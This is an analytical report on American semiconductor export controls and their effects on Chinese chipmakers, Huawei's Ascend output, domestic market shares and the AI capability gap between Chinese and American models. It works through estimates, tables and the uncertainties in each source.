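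The study examines Entity List additions separately. After a listing, firms performed worse in the same technology field and in downstream fields, which build on its inventions. Firms in upstream fields, which supply its ideas, became more productive and produced more high-quality inventions. In an earlier draft from January 2022, Han and colleagues reported that the market value of firms in the listed fields had risen, so some of these results depend on the method or the years covered.

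Cao and colleagues also find that patenting rose modestly upstream and fell downstream. The two studies are not fully independent, because both use the same list and define upstream fields by patent citations. The results for suppliers in the 2007 study are similar, though that evidence has problems. A gain upstream is plausible because listed firms that turn to Chinese suppliers can advise them on what to improve. For chips, the Chinese firms most likely to benefit would be makers of tools, materials and design software.

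### American chip companies

Controls could also slow innovation in the United States, because companies that lose Chinese sales have less money for research. Andreas Schumacher's CSIS study *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* finds no evidence of this among the 30 companies in the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, a share index of leading American and allied chip firms. Schumacher read transcripts of the companies' investor calls and counted a company as affected if it said on a call that the controls had affected it. He then compared research spending in the two years before and after each control.

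| Control | Research spending, affected companies | Research spending, others | Patent filings, affected companies | Patent filings, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei listing, May 2019 | About +30% | About +30% | +21% | +12% |
| Chip rules, October 2022 | +68% | +27% | Not yet available | Not yet available |

Patent offices usually publish applications 18 months after filing, so the study could not count patents for the 2022 rules.

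The companies affected by the 2022 rules were largely those that gained most from the AI boom. Even if the controls had reduced the growth in their research spending from 85 per cent to the 68 per cent that Schumacher found, it would still have exceeded the 27 per cent growth at other companies. He lists the boom first among his possible explanations, and also mentions government subsidies for chipmakers.

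Each company counts equally in the averages, so one very fast-growing company can greatly raise the average of a small group. In a hypothetical group of ten, nine increases of 48 per cent and one of 250 per cent would average 68 per cent. Schumacher also chose the companies from the September 2024 index, and a company that had shrunk badly might have dropped out by then.

A better test would compare companies that sell to the same AI data centres but earned different shares of their revenue in China before the controls. If the controls reduce research, the companies that relied more on China should have increased their research budgets less.

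In contrast to CSIS, a Peking University study by Liu and colleagues found that innovation output fell among 160 American suppliers to Chinese firms after those firms were added to the Entity List. Most of these suppliers did not benefit from the AI boom. The CSIS result is therefore good evidence that the largest chip companies could still afford more research, but weak evidence that the controls did them no harm.

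### How revenue can fall while patents rise

Listed Chinese firms lost a large part of their revenue, as Albertson and colleagues found, yet some studies report that such firms applied for more patents. Both can be true of the same firm. The figures below are invented:

| | Before the listing | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 100 | 60 |
| Research spending | 10 | 10 |
| Research spending as a share of revenue | 10% | 17% |
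| Engineers' main task | New products | Replacing American parts |
| Patent applications | 20 | 28 |

The firm keeps its engineers and assigns them to replace American parts. It can apply for a patent on each redesigned circuit or component, even if the new part only does what the American one did. Some applications may also come from research the firm finished before the listing.

Government money can help pay for research while sales are low. Hayakawa and Yang find that subsidies to listed firms rose by about 23 per cent, but only in the year of the listing. The increase was concentrated among firms whose licence applications faced a presumption of denial. If subsidies fall back while sales stay low, a firm may eventually have to cut its research, and an early rise in patents would then be temporary.

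Revenue and patents can also move in opposite directions because they come from different firms. If a listed phone maker shrinks while its new Chinese suppliers file more patents, national patent totals may rise even though the phone maker does less research.

### Patents and manufacturing ability

Patent counts are a poor measure of how good the inventions are. Researchers can instead count only Chinese inventions that firms also patented in the United States, since few firms would pay for a second application for a worthless invention. But *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (2026) reports that only about 1 per cent of Chinese patents have an American counterpart. A listed firm that has given up on the American market also has less reason to file there, so its count of such patents could fall even if its inventions were improving.

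Citations are another guide to patent quality, but they take years to accumulate, and inventors tend to cite patents from their own country. They are more useful for tracing where ideas come from. VoxChina's *AI Patents in the United States and China* reports that the two countries are converging in how much AI they patent, but that Chinese AI patents still rely heavily on American technology.

Even a good patent does not show that a firm can manufacture the product. To get one, an inventor has to describe something new that works, but does not have to make it reliably or at a reasonable cost. Firms often keep the details that make a factory productive, such as exact temperatures and gas flows, as trade secrets. Research spending similarly measures what a firm paid, not whether the project succeeded.

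Chipmaking depends on those details because small error rates add up over a long process. Suppose a chip needs 1,000 steps, and a fault at any step ruins it. If each step succeeds 99.9 per cent of the time, the share of working chips is:

$$0.999^{1000} \approx 37\%$$

Two factories could hold the same patents and spend the same amount on research, yet get very different numbers of working chips from each wafer. If making a chip takes 1,000 steps and any failed step ruins it, a factory where each step succeeds 99.9 per cent of the time would get about 37 per cent working chips. A factory where each step succeeds 99.99 per cent of the time would get about 90 per cent, or nearly two and a half times as many.

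## Production and market shares in China's chip industry

Chinese companies almost certainly sold more than half of the AI chips that buyers in China received in the first half of 2026, up from 41 per cent in 2025. But many of those chips contain foreign memory, and unit counts are a poor measure of computing power. Analysts disagree about how much of the shift American export controls caused.

### Clues to undisclosed output

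Huawei does not publish how many Ascend chips it makes, so analysts combine evidence from different steps of production. Tool purchases set an upper limit on what a factory can make. SemiAnalysis's *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) estimates that Huawei spent $7.3 billion on tools for its own factories in 2024, up from almost nothing in 2022. But some tools sit unused. In July 2024, the heads of the Dutch toolmakers ASML and ASM said Chinese customers were struggling to "digest" what they had bought, according to Gregory Allen's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, published by CSIS.

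Wafer capacity is the number of silicon wafers a factory can process each month. Patel and colleagues estimate that SMIC could process 45,000 a month at the seven-nanometre node or below by the end of 2025, and 60,000 in 2026. SMIC has to divide those wafers between phone chips and AI chips.

Yield is the share of chips on a wafer that work. In July 2025 Epoch AI cited yields below 50 per cent at SMIC's seven-nanometre node, compared with 90 per cent at TSMC. Tom's Hardware reports that about one in five of Cambricon's AI chips meets its specifications. If Cambricon raised that to two in five, it would double its output from the same number of wafers.

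In a teardown, engineers open a finished chip to identify who made its parts. One teardown of Huawei's Ascend 910C found processor dies (the individual pieces of silicon) from TSMC and memory from Samsung or SK Hynix. An estimate of Huawei's output based only on SMIC's factories would therefore have been too low. Patel and colleagues say Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million dies from TSMC. They estimate that Huawei produced 507,000 chips in 2024, compared with a widely reported figure of 200,000.

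Memory supply also limits production. Chinese firms stockpiled about 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), enough for 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs at eight stacks each. Samsung shipped seven million of those stacks in the month after the United States announced HBM controls in December 2024, before exporters had to comply.

Company accounts are more reliable but cover only firms that publish them. Moore Threads, a Chinese designer of graphics processors, reported revenue of 1.74 billion yuan for the first half of 2026, up 147 per cent, according to Global Times' *China's 'Nvidia alternative' Moore Threads posts 147.42% growth in H1 revenue* (2026). But revenue is hard to convert into a number of chips. Caixin Global (2026) reports that three listed Chinese AI chipmakers increasingly sell complete systems with software, and that their inventories swelled in the same half-year. Procurement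 notices from state-owned buyers can give the type and number of chips in an order, but private companies such as ByteDance do not have to publish such notices.

### From wafers to finished AI chips

The calculation starts with the processor. If defects fall at random on a wafer, the chance that a die has none is:

$$Y = e^{-DA}$$

The share of dies that work can be estimated as e^(−AD), where A is the area of the die and D is the average number of defects per unit of area. Epoch AI's study of Huawei's production assumes a 70 per cent yield for a Huawei phone chip of 137 square millimetres, which implies 0.26 defects per square centimetre. Huawei's newest AI chip, the Ascend 950, has two dies of about 400 square millimetres each. At the same defect rate, 35 per cent of these dies would work, compared with 18 per cent of the dies for the older 910C, which has two of about 665 square millimetres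 each.

A standard wafer has room for about 143 of the smaller dies. At a 35 per cent yield, 50 would work, enough for 25 chips with two dies each. If a fifth of the chips fail in packaging, 20 are left. With 5,000 wafers a month, about a tenth of its advanced capacity, SMIC could then supply 1.2 million chips a year.

HBM is much scarcer. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, was starting about 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025, and SemiAnalysis expected it to reach 30,000 a month by the end of 2026. Epoch AI assumes it takes five months from starting a wafer to finishing an AI chip, so only wafers started between August 2025 and July 2026 count towards 2026 output. The two yields and the number of memory dies per wafer in the table below are illustrative assumptions.

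| Step | Result | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| HBM wafers that CXMT starts in those 12 months | 106,000 | SemiAnalysis's monthly rates, with steady growth between them and from zero at the start of 2025 |
| Wafers for Huawei | 90,000 | Epoch AI: 75% of CXMT's, plus all of those from XMC, a smaller firm with a tenth of CXMT's output |
| Working memory dies | 22.5 million | Assumed: 500 dies per wafer, half of which work |
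| Working stacks of eight dies | 1.4 million | Assumed: half of the stacks work |
| Sets of four stacks, one set per chip | 350,000 | Epoch AI's description of the Ascend 950DT |
| Finished chips | 280,000 | 80% survive packaging, Epoch AI's assumption for earlier Ascends |

Epoch AI's own median is 240,000. The similarity is not independent confirmation, because most of the inputs are the same and the rest are guesses. Changing one input at a time shows which guesses matter most:

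| Input | Range tried | Finished chips |
|---|---|---|
| Share of memory dies that work | 30–70% | 170,000–390,000 |
| Share of stacks that work | 30–70% | 170,000–390,000 |
| CXMT's monthly HBM wafers at the end of 2026 | 20,000–40,000 | 230,000–340,000 |
| Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM | 60–90% | 230,000–330,000 |
| Share of chips that survive packaging | 70–90% | 250,000–320,000 |

Most of the error comes from the two memory yields. If both are at the bottom of their ranges, Huawei gets about 100,000 chips, and if both are at the top, it gets 550,000. Mistakes about timing can cause an even larger error. An analyst who treated 30,000 wafers a month as the average for the whole year and assumed no delay would estimate about 960,000 chips.

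Most of Huawei's 2026 output does not depend on Chinese HBM at all, according to Epoch AI:

| Chip | Source of memory | Units in 2026 (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower non-HBM memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled Samsung HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million |

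The 950PR makes up half of Epoch's estimate, and its production figure comes from a press report of Huawei's plans. An error in that figure would affect the estimate more than an error in CXMT's yields. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues forecast that without more foreign HBM, Huawei would make fewer than a million Ascends in 2026, because they considered slower memory unsuitable for leading models. Huawei used slower memory anyway in the 950PR, which is built for the stage of running a model that depends least on memory speed. Without the 950PR, Epoch's estimate would also be below a million.

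### Market shares in AI chips

The market research firm IDC counts AI chip shipments to Chinese data centres. Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of of local market* gives IDC's figures for 2025, and 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026) gives those for the first half of 2026.

| Company | Share of units, 2025 | Share of units, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 55% | 34% |
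| Huawei | 20% | 28% |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 7% | 7% |
| Cambricon | 3% | 5% |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 3% | 4% |
| Hygon | 2% | 3% |

Nvidia shipped 678,000 chips in the first half of 2026, 44 per cent fewer than a year earlier. Huawei shipped 572,000, up from a little over 300,000. It would have to ship about 930,000 in the second half to reach 1.5 million for the year. Cambricon's 5 per cent share comes to about 100,000 chips, a fifth of its reported target of 500,000 for 2026.

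The research firm TrendForce projected that domestic firms would take 50 per cent of China's AI chip market in 2026, according to CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*. By units, they had probably passed 50 per cent by midyear. The five Chinese firms in the table together had 47 per cent, which excludes six others that IDC tracks. If AMD and other foreign sellers kept the 4 per cent that AMD had in 2025, the Chinese share was about 62 per cent. Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, also put the Chinese share above half in July. The full-year figure could be lower, because Nvidia's H200s began to reach Chinese customers only in August.

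IDC does not specify which Nvidia chips it counted. Tom's Hardware reports that Jensen Huang has said Nvidia's share in China has "dropped to zero", which is hard to reconcile with IDC's count of 678,000 chips in six months. Huang may have meant Nvidia's own sales of AI chips under licence, while IDC may also have counted less powerful products, resold stock or smuggled chips.

This uncertainty hardly affects the share by units, but it can change which company leads by computing power. Huawei expects $12 billion of AI chip revenue in 2026, or about $8,000 per chip if it ships 1.5 million. Epoch's estimates imply an average of 0.59 H100-equivalents per chip. The table uses these averages to calculate Huawei's share of the two companies' combined shipments in two extreme cases.

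| If Nvidia's chips were all | Huawei's share of units | Of revenue | Of computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20s (about $12,500 and 0.15 H100-equivalents each) | 46% | 35% | 77% |
| Blackwell chips (about $40,000 and 2.5 H100-equivalents each) | 46% | 14% | 17% |

Neither extreme is likely, but both are consistent with the same unit count. Estimates for Chinese firms also depend on which chips are counted. In April, DIGITIMES estimated that Chinese vendors would ship 2.12 million high-end AI chips in 2026, up 136 per cent from 2025. That implies about 900,000 in 2025, little more than half of IDC's 1.65 million, presumably because IDC also counts weaker chips.

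IDC calculates market share by brand, so a Huawei Ascend chip with a TSMC processor and Samsung memory counts as Chinese. Huawei shipped about 812,000 chips in 2025, and much of that production relied on foreign parts. Of the 1.5 million chips in Epoch's 2026 estimate, about 510,000 use foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM). If Huawei runs out of foreign memory, its market share could fall even as Chinese HBM production grows.

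### A larger share of a smaller supply

A domestic share can rise because Chinese firms sell more, because foreign firms sell less, or both. The figures here are invented:

| | Foreign chips | Chinese chips | Total | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the control | 90 | 10 | 100 | 10% |
| After the control | 20 | 30 | 50 | 60% |

Chinese firms triple their output and take most of the market, yet buyers have half as many chips as before.

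The actual market has not shrunk like this, at least by units. *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026), a summary by the investment firm AdValorem, reports that IDC counted about 2.0 million chips in the first half of 2026, the same pace as in 2025, when the total was about 4.0 million. Nvidia shipped roughly 530,000 fewer chips than a year earlier. Shipments of AI chips other than graphics processors, most of them Chinese, rose by about 450,000 to just over a million, which made up for most of the loss. But flat shipments were a poor result during a worldwide boom in AI chips, and buyers may have wanted far more.

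Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei could have produced more than five million 910Cs in 2026 if high-bandwidth memory (HBM) were plentiful and all of SMIC's advanced wafers went into Ascend chips, but that domestic HBM would support only about 300,000. The first figure is a ceiling because SMIC has other customers. Export controls seem to have sent customers to Huawei by limiting Nvidia's sales, but also made it harder for Huawei to serve them by limiting its access to HBM.

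### Market shares in chipmaking tools

Chinese toolmakers have gained a large share of the market for some types of machine and very little for others. The CSIS study of localisation, by Sujai Shivakumar, Charles Wessner and Thomas Howell, gives these figures:

| Type of tool | Chinese suppliers' position |
|---|---|
| All tools, before the controls | 10–15% of the Chinese market |
| All tools, 2024 | 25% |
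| All tools, 2025 | 35% |
| Etching and thin-film deposition | 40% |
| Oxidation and diffusion furnaces for SMIC's 28-nanometre production | 60% from one firm, Naura |

Chinese scientists have reportedly built an EUV lithography prototype with parts from old ASML machines, but Epoch AI expects China will not produce its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030.

The study says that the 35 per cent share exceeds a Made in China 2025 target of 30 per cent, but the two figures cover different sets of tools. The share covers all tools, while the 2015 technical roadmap, as Allen quotes it, set the 30 per cent target for tools at the 20- to 14-nanometre nodes. The study also says that the gains probably came mostly from mature nodes, meaning older processes such as 28 nanometres. The roadmap's target for tools at the 90- to 32-nanometre nodes was 50 per cent by 2020.

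Chinese toolmakers' share of tool sales in China rose from 25 to 35 per cent in 2025, and most of that gain probably came from higher sales rather than a slump in imports after the stockpiling of 2023. If their sales had stayed flat, imports would have had to fall by 38 per cent to produce the same rise, but Japanese equipment exports to China barely fell that year. If all imports had stayed level, Chinese toolmakers' sales would have grown by about 60 per cent.

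### Controls or earlier policy

Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell argue that the controls gave Chinese suppliers the customers they had lacked. Beijing had pressed companies to buy Chinese chips for decades, with poor results, because foreign chips were better. CSET's *Summary of Chokepoints* describes the same problem in a 2018 Chinese state newspaper series on 35 technologies that China had to import. Companies preferred trusted foreign suppliers to untested domestic ones. Once Washington could cut off a foreign supplier at any time, buying Chinese chips helped protect companies from losing their supply and gave local firms the orders and feedback they needed to improve.

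Allen argues that China's drive for self-reliance began before the American controls. A 2006 science plan already called for self-sufficiency in semiconductors, and the 2015 roadmap set targets by type of tool, three years before the American restrictions on ZTE, a Chinese telecoms firm. The "Big Fund" invested in the toolmaker AMEC in 2015. Research spending at eight listed Chinese toolmakers grew very fast before and after the controls, though somewhat more slowly after 2021. Allen does not dispute that the controls made Beijing and Chinese firms more determined, but says that determination alone is not enough to produce working machines.

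If guaranteed customers were the main cause, Chinese firms' market share should stay low until a control and then rise fastest in the restricted products. If earlier policy was the main cause, their share should already be rising before the control, and it should rise about as fast in unrestricted products as in restricted ones.

The timing suggests that export controls did more than Chinese industrial policy to reduce Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market. Nvidia had about 90 per cent of the market before the controls began, despite years of official support for domestic chips, and its share has since fallen to about a third. But Beijing's own limits on buying Nvidia chips contributed to the fall, and its earlier support for domestic chips ensured that companies such as Huawei and Cambricon existed to take the orders.

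The evidence on tools is harder to interpret. According to the estimates Allen cites, the Chinese share was 10 to 15 per cent through 2021 and 9.6 to 15 per cent in 2023. The big increase came in 2024 and 2025. The controls could plausibly take two years to affect the share of new tools, and the rush to buy foreign machines in 2023 would have held the share down. Allen's data end before most of the increase, so they cannot rule out a late effect. But part of the increase may reflect a change in method, because the estimates for different years come from different sources.

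The starting date is also uncertain. The memory maker YMTC began replacing American suppliers in 2019, a project that occupied more than 800 people at YMTC and its suppliers. No significant American control applied to YMTC at the time, but its managers were reacting to what had happened to ZTE. A comparison that began in October 2022 would count this project as part of the earlier trend, although it was an effect of American controls on another company.

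Chinese capacity for mature chips grew four times as fast as world demand between 2014 and 2025, and China now has about half of the world's capacity for them. The earlier-policy account predicts this growth. Washington has largely not restricted mature chips, but its controls affected them indirectly, so they are a less clean test of that account than they seem. Some buyers switched to Chinese mature chips as a precaution against future restrictions, and Allen says that Chinese chipmakers shifted their investment to older nodes once they could not buy advanced tools. The growth figure covers the whole period, so it does not show how much of the expansion came before these reactions.

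Allen also points to solar cells and electric cars, where China came to lead the world without any American controls. These industries show that controls are not necessary for Chinese success, but they leave open whether controls have an effect, and both products are easier to make than advanced chips. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Made in China 2025* (2025) likewise found that China met most of its targets in technologies with long and consistent state support. Chips had that support too, yet domestic production supplied only about 30 per cent of Chinese demand in 2025, against a target of 70 per cent.

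Comparing types of tool also leaves the effect of the controls on localisation unclear. Chinese firms have done best in etching and deposition for mature nodes, where Chinese factories can still buy many foreign machines, and worst in advanced lithography, where the restrictions are tightest. This suggests that stricter controls do not simply produce more localisation. But advanced lithography is also the hardest technology to copy, so firms could have a strong incentive to develop it for years without producing a machine.

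*US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'* (Hale, September 2026) reported on a study that found Chinese companies had benefited from the restrictions. Progress since the controls began would not by itself establish this, because Beijing was already working on many of the same technologies. A better test could use the 35 chokepoints from 2018, only some of which later came under American controls. Researchers could compare how quickly Chinese suppliers gained ground in controlled and uncontrolled technologies of similar difficulty.

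On present evidence, the controls probably explain much of the timing of the shift in AI chips and some of the recent growth in tools. Earlier policy better explains why China had suppliers ready and why it expanded so much in mature chips. Wessner has since argued in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* (2026) that controls can delay China's progress but cannot by themselves secure a lasting American lead.

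## Computing power and AI models

From 2023 to the end of 2025, the best Chinese AI models trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months, according to Epoch AI. American chip controls applied throughout those years, but the gap does not by itself measure their effect, because a developer short of chips can still match a rival's test scores by copying its methods, training for longer or serving fewer users. A shortage should show up in late releases, higher prices and limits on use before it shows up in test scores.

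### How developers use chips

Training adjusts a model's parameters until it performs well on the training data. The first stage, pretraining, uses trillions of words of text, and later stages teach the model to follow instructions and to reason. Before a large run, researchers test their ideas in many smaller experiments. The finished model also uses chips each time it responds to a request, which is called inference.

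The length of a training run depends on how many chips the developer has:

$$\text{days} = \frac{C}{n \times s \times u \times 86{,}400}$$

A training run takes C / (n × s × u × 86,400) days, where C is the number of operations the run needs, n is the number of chips, s is each chip's peak speed in operations per second, u is the share of that speed the chips reach in practice, and 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used 3.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train its V3 model. If each chip had a peak speed of 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second and reached 40 per cent of it, 2,000 chips would train the model in 49 days, and 1,000 chips would train the same model in 98 days.

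A developer with too few chips can compensate by training for longer, but only up to a point. Epoch AI roughly estimates that Grok 4, from the American company xAI, took 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, which would keep the same 2,000 chips busy for about 20 years. A chip shortage therefore delays a model of V3's size but can make the largest models impractical to train.

A developer can also move chips from one kind of work to another. In this invented example, a company has 100 units of computing power and loses 40 that it rented abroad:

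| | Before | If it protects its users | If it protects its next model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving users | 50 | 50 | 20 |
| Experiments | 30 | 5 | 20 |
| Training | 20 | 5 | 20 |
| Length of the next training run | 3 months | 12 months | 3 months |
| What outsiders notice | – | A late release | Higher prices or limits on use |

The company's test scores do not fall in either case, because its existing model works as well as before. The effect of running fewer experiments takes even longer to appear. With 5 units instead of 30, researchers can test only a sixth as many ideas, and the models that would have used those ideas may be years away.

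There is some evidence of this kind of rationing. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) reports that DeepSeek restricted access for outside software developers after it released its R1 model, presumably because it had too few chips to meet demand. But R1 became popular so suddenly that demand could have overwhelmed even a company with no limits on its chip purchases. The same article cites reports that up to 80 per cent of China's AI chips may be unused, many of them in data centres that state-owned firms run badly, so a developer could be short of chips even if the country as a whole is not.

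Prices are hard to interpret too. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported in July that Kimi K3, from the Chinese start-up Moonshot, cost 40 per cent less than Anthropic's Opus 4.8. But the testing company Artificial Analysis found that K3 cost more than Opus 4.8 to run on office work and took nearly an hour per task (*Kimi K3*, 2026), probably because K3 costs less per word but uses far more words. The price of renting one type of chip, or of using one unchanged model, would be a better sign of a shortage.

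Since late 2024, developers have also improved results by having models reason at length before they answer. Caputo (2025) argues in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that this weakens rules that rely on the scale of pretraining, including chip controls. But longer reasoning uses more computing power for each answer, so a chip shortage may simply affect users more and training less.

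### The gap in points and months

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many tests into a single scale. Its top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so a difference in points can be roughly converted into months.

| Date | Best Chinese model | Best American model | Gap in points | Gap in months, at 14 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1, 139.3 | OpenAI's o1, 142.7 | 3.4 | 2.9 |
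| December 2025 | Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, 145.3 | Google's Gemini 3 Pro, 154.0 | 8.7 | 7.5 |
| May 2026 | Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, 151.6 | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, 159.4 | 7.8 | 6.6 |

These scores come from different editions of the index, and each edition recalculates the scores of older models. In the May 2026 edition, the best Chinese model of December 2025 is DeepSeek-V3.2 instead of Qwen3-Max, and the gap for that month shrinks from 8.7 to 7.7 points. The scores also have wide margins of error. In the earlier edition, the range for Qwen3-Max was about 140 to 153.

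The gap in months also depends on the method. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 explains that an analyst can count from the American model scoring just above the Chinese one, count from the one scoring just below it, or compare smooth trend lines. Kimi K2.6 came out in April 2026. Gemini 3 Pro had scored slightly higher five months earlier, and GPT-5 had scored slightly lower eight months earlier, so either five or eight months is a defensible estimate of the gap.

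Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months and 8 points. At 14 points a year, an 8-point gap would equal almost seven months. The measured gap in months can differ from the one implied by points because American companies sometimes gain many points in a single release.

A second index, from Artificial Analysis, covers the rest of 2026. The July scores below come from *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, and the others come from Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026).

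| Date | Best Chinese model | Best American model | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | – | – | 4 |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3, 57 | Claude Fable 5, 60 | 3 |
| About early November 2026 | 46 | 58 | 12 |
| 8 December 2026 | MiniMax-M4, 47 | Claude Fable 5.2, 65 | 18 |

Part of the increase in the gap from 3 to 18 points comes from a new version of the test. Kimi K3 scored 57 in July, but no Chinese model scored above 47 in December, so K3 must have lost at least ten points if it was still in the ranking. The new version gives 60 per cent of the weight to unpublished questions and 55 per cent to complex agentic tasks, two categories that overlap. Developers cannot tune a model to questions they have not seen, so the new scores may be more accurate, and the July scores may have overstated the Chinese models' ability.

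The increase in the gap from 12 to 18 points is easier to trust, because both scores appear to come from the same version. The best American score rose by 7 points in a little over a month, while the best Chinese score rose by 1. The November 2026 rule on rented computing is very unlikely to have caused the increase, because any model released by early December was mostly trained before the rule took effect.

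Other sources express the gap as a percentage. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026) reports Stanford University's finding that the best American model led by 2.7 per cent in March. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites Bloomberg Intelligence figures of 9 per cent in May and 6 per cent in June. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state newspaper China Daily, gave about 3 per cent in October. These percentages depend on where a scale begins. The May gap on Epoch AI's index is about 5 per cent of the top score, but if every model's score were 100 points higher, the same gap would be 3 per cent.

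The choice of task can affect a comparison of models more than the choice of index. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reports that K3 ranked first in human preference for website code. On the hardest level of a mathematics test, it solved about 39 per cent of the problems, while some American models solved close to 90 per cent. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted that an unofficial estimate on Epoch AI's index put K3 exactly on the Chinese trend line, and guessed that K3 was about six months behind overall.

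### Other causes of the gap

Better methods can make up for a large difference in computing power. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1 used about a fifth as many operations as OpenAI's GPT-4, which came out almost two years earlier. Yet R1 scored 139 on the index, compared with 126 for GPT-4. Models from two countries can also score within a few points of each other when the countries have very different amounts of hardware. In March 2025, two months after R1's release, the United States had about 75 per cent of the AI supercomputer performance recorded in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, and China had 15 per cent.

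A shortage of computing power may encourage research into methods that use less of it. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* finds that after the 2022 controls, Chinese research shifted towards such methods, including model compression and more efficient inference. But published methods help competitors too. Suppose an American company has 50 units of computing power and a Chinese one has 10. If the Chinese company doubles its efficiency, it can do the work of 20 units, which narrows the ratio from 5:1 to 2.5:1. Once it publishes the method and the American company adopts it, the ratio returns to 5:1, although both companies now have better models.

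A developer can also use distillation, which means training its model on the outputs of a stronger one. *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that American federal agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models, though analysts say distillation is not the only explanation for the companies' progress. If distillation is common, the gap between American and Chinese models partly measures how long copying takes. A better American model then also improves the Chinese models trained on its outputs, whatever chips their developers have.

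American efforts to stop distillation make late 2026 particularly hard to interpret. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) lists a crackdown on distillation and export controls among the pressures that could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. If the gap grows in 2027, an analyst who looked only at chip rules would also attribute the effect of the distillation crackdown to them.

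Chips bought before a rule takes effect also keep working afterward. Tencent spent 81.4 billion yuan on equipment and other long-term assets in the third quarter of 2026, more than six times as much as a year earlier (Ganglani, 2026, *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips*). Any chips included in that sum can train models for years. New rules mostly restrict additions to a company's stock of chips, so their effect on models should grow as older chips become less competitive.

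The gap between American and Chinese developers depends on the progress of both. If American developers speed up because investors give them more money, the gap grows even if Chinese developers lose nothing.

### DeepSeek and the H800

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. It trained both on Nvidia's H800, which was legal to sell to China until the October 2023 rule took effect. R1 scored close to the best American models, and the Nasdaq index fell by more than 3 per cent on 27 January 2025 as investors reacted to the model.

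Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* argues that the controls may have sped up China's progress by forcing its engineers to do more with less. The argument depends partly on DeepSeek's own account of how little the training cost. The cost of a final training run also excludes the experiments that led to it, which may have needed many more chips.

The other reading is that DeepSeek succeeded because the first controls were weak. The H800 matched the banned H100 except for its slower links to other chips. DeepSeek also had years of work and a wealthy parent behind it. In CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, Gregory Allen stresses that the company "did not come out of nowhere" and traces it to its parent, High-Flyer Capital Management. On this view, V3 and R1 are evidence about the 2022 rule but provide little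 evidence about the stricter rules that followed.

Data from an American competitor help to test the first reading. In August 2025, OpenAI released an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, that used about 4.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations and scored 139.6 on Epoch AI's index. DeepSeek's R1 used 4.0 × 10<sup>24</sup> and scored 139.3. OpenAI had far better access to chips and still built a similarly efficient model, so scarcity is not necessary for efficiency. But DeepSeek reached this efficiency more than six months earlier, and OpenAI could learn from what DeepSeek had published. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether scarcity helped DeepSeek to do so first.

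Later evidence fits the second reading somewhat better. The gap on Epoch AI's index grew from about 3 points when R1 came out to almost 9 at the end of 2025. But this was an imperfect test of how Chinese developers would do without new chips, because they could still use smuggled chips, rent computing power abroad and, for part of 2025, buy H20s. In July 2025, AI Frontiers concluded that the controls had not seriously slowed improvement in Chinese models, though it said the difference in computing power might matter more within a year or two.

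### Warnings from Chinese developers

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that money was not a problem for the company and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". His remark is good evidence that the controls reduced DeepSeek's access to chips, but weaker evidence that they made its models worse. He also had a reason to emphasize the shortage, since a company's achievements look more impressive when its chips are scarce.

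Tencent and Alibaba reported their results in the week that BIS released the November 2026 rule. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that the company would need longer to train its next Hunyuan model and that the rule "sets everyone back in China". *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (Chan, 2026) quotes him as saying that all Chinese developers now had less advanced computing power to work with. But James Mitchell, the chief strategy officer, saw no effect on Tencent's cloud business, which mainly runs finished models and could do so on a "surprisingly limited number" of Chinese chips.

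Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said that the rule would affect the next year's products and that growth in cloud revenue could slow from 53 per cent in the latest quarter to between 30 and 45 per cent. He thought it too early to judge the effect on Alibaba's Qwen models. He also said that chips from T-Head, Alibaba's own chip unit, could already support training very large models.

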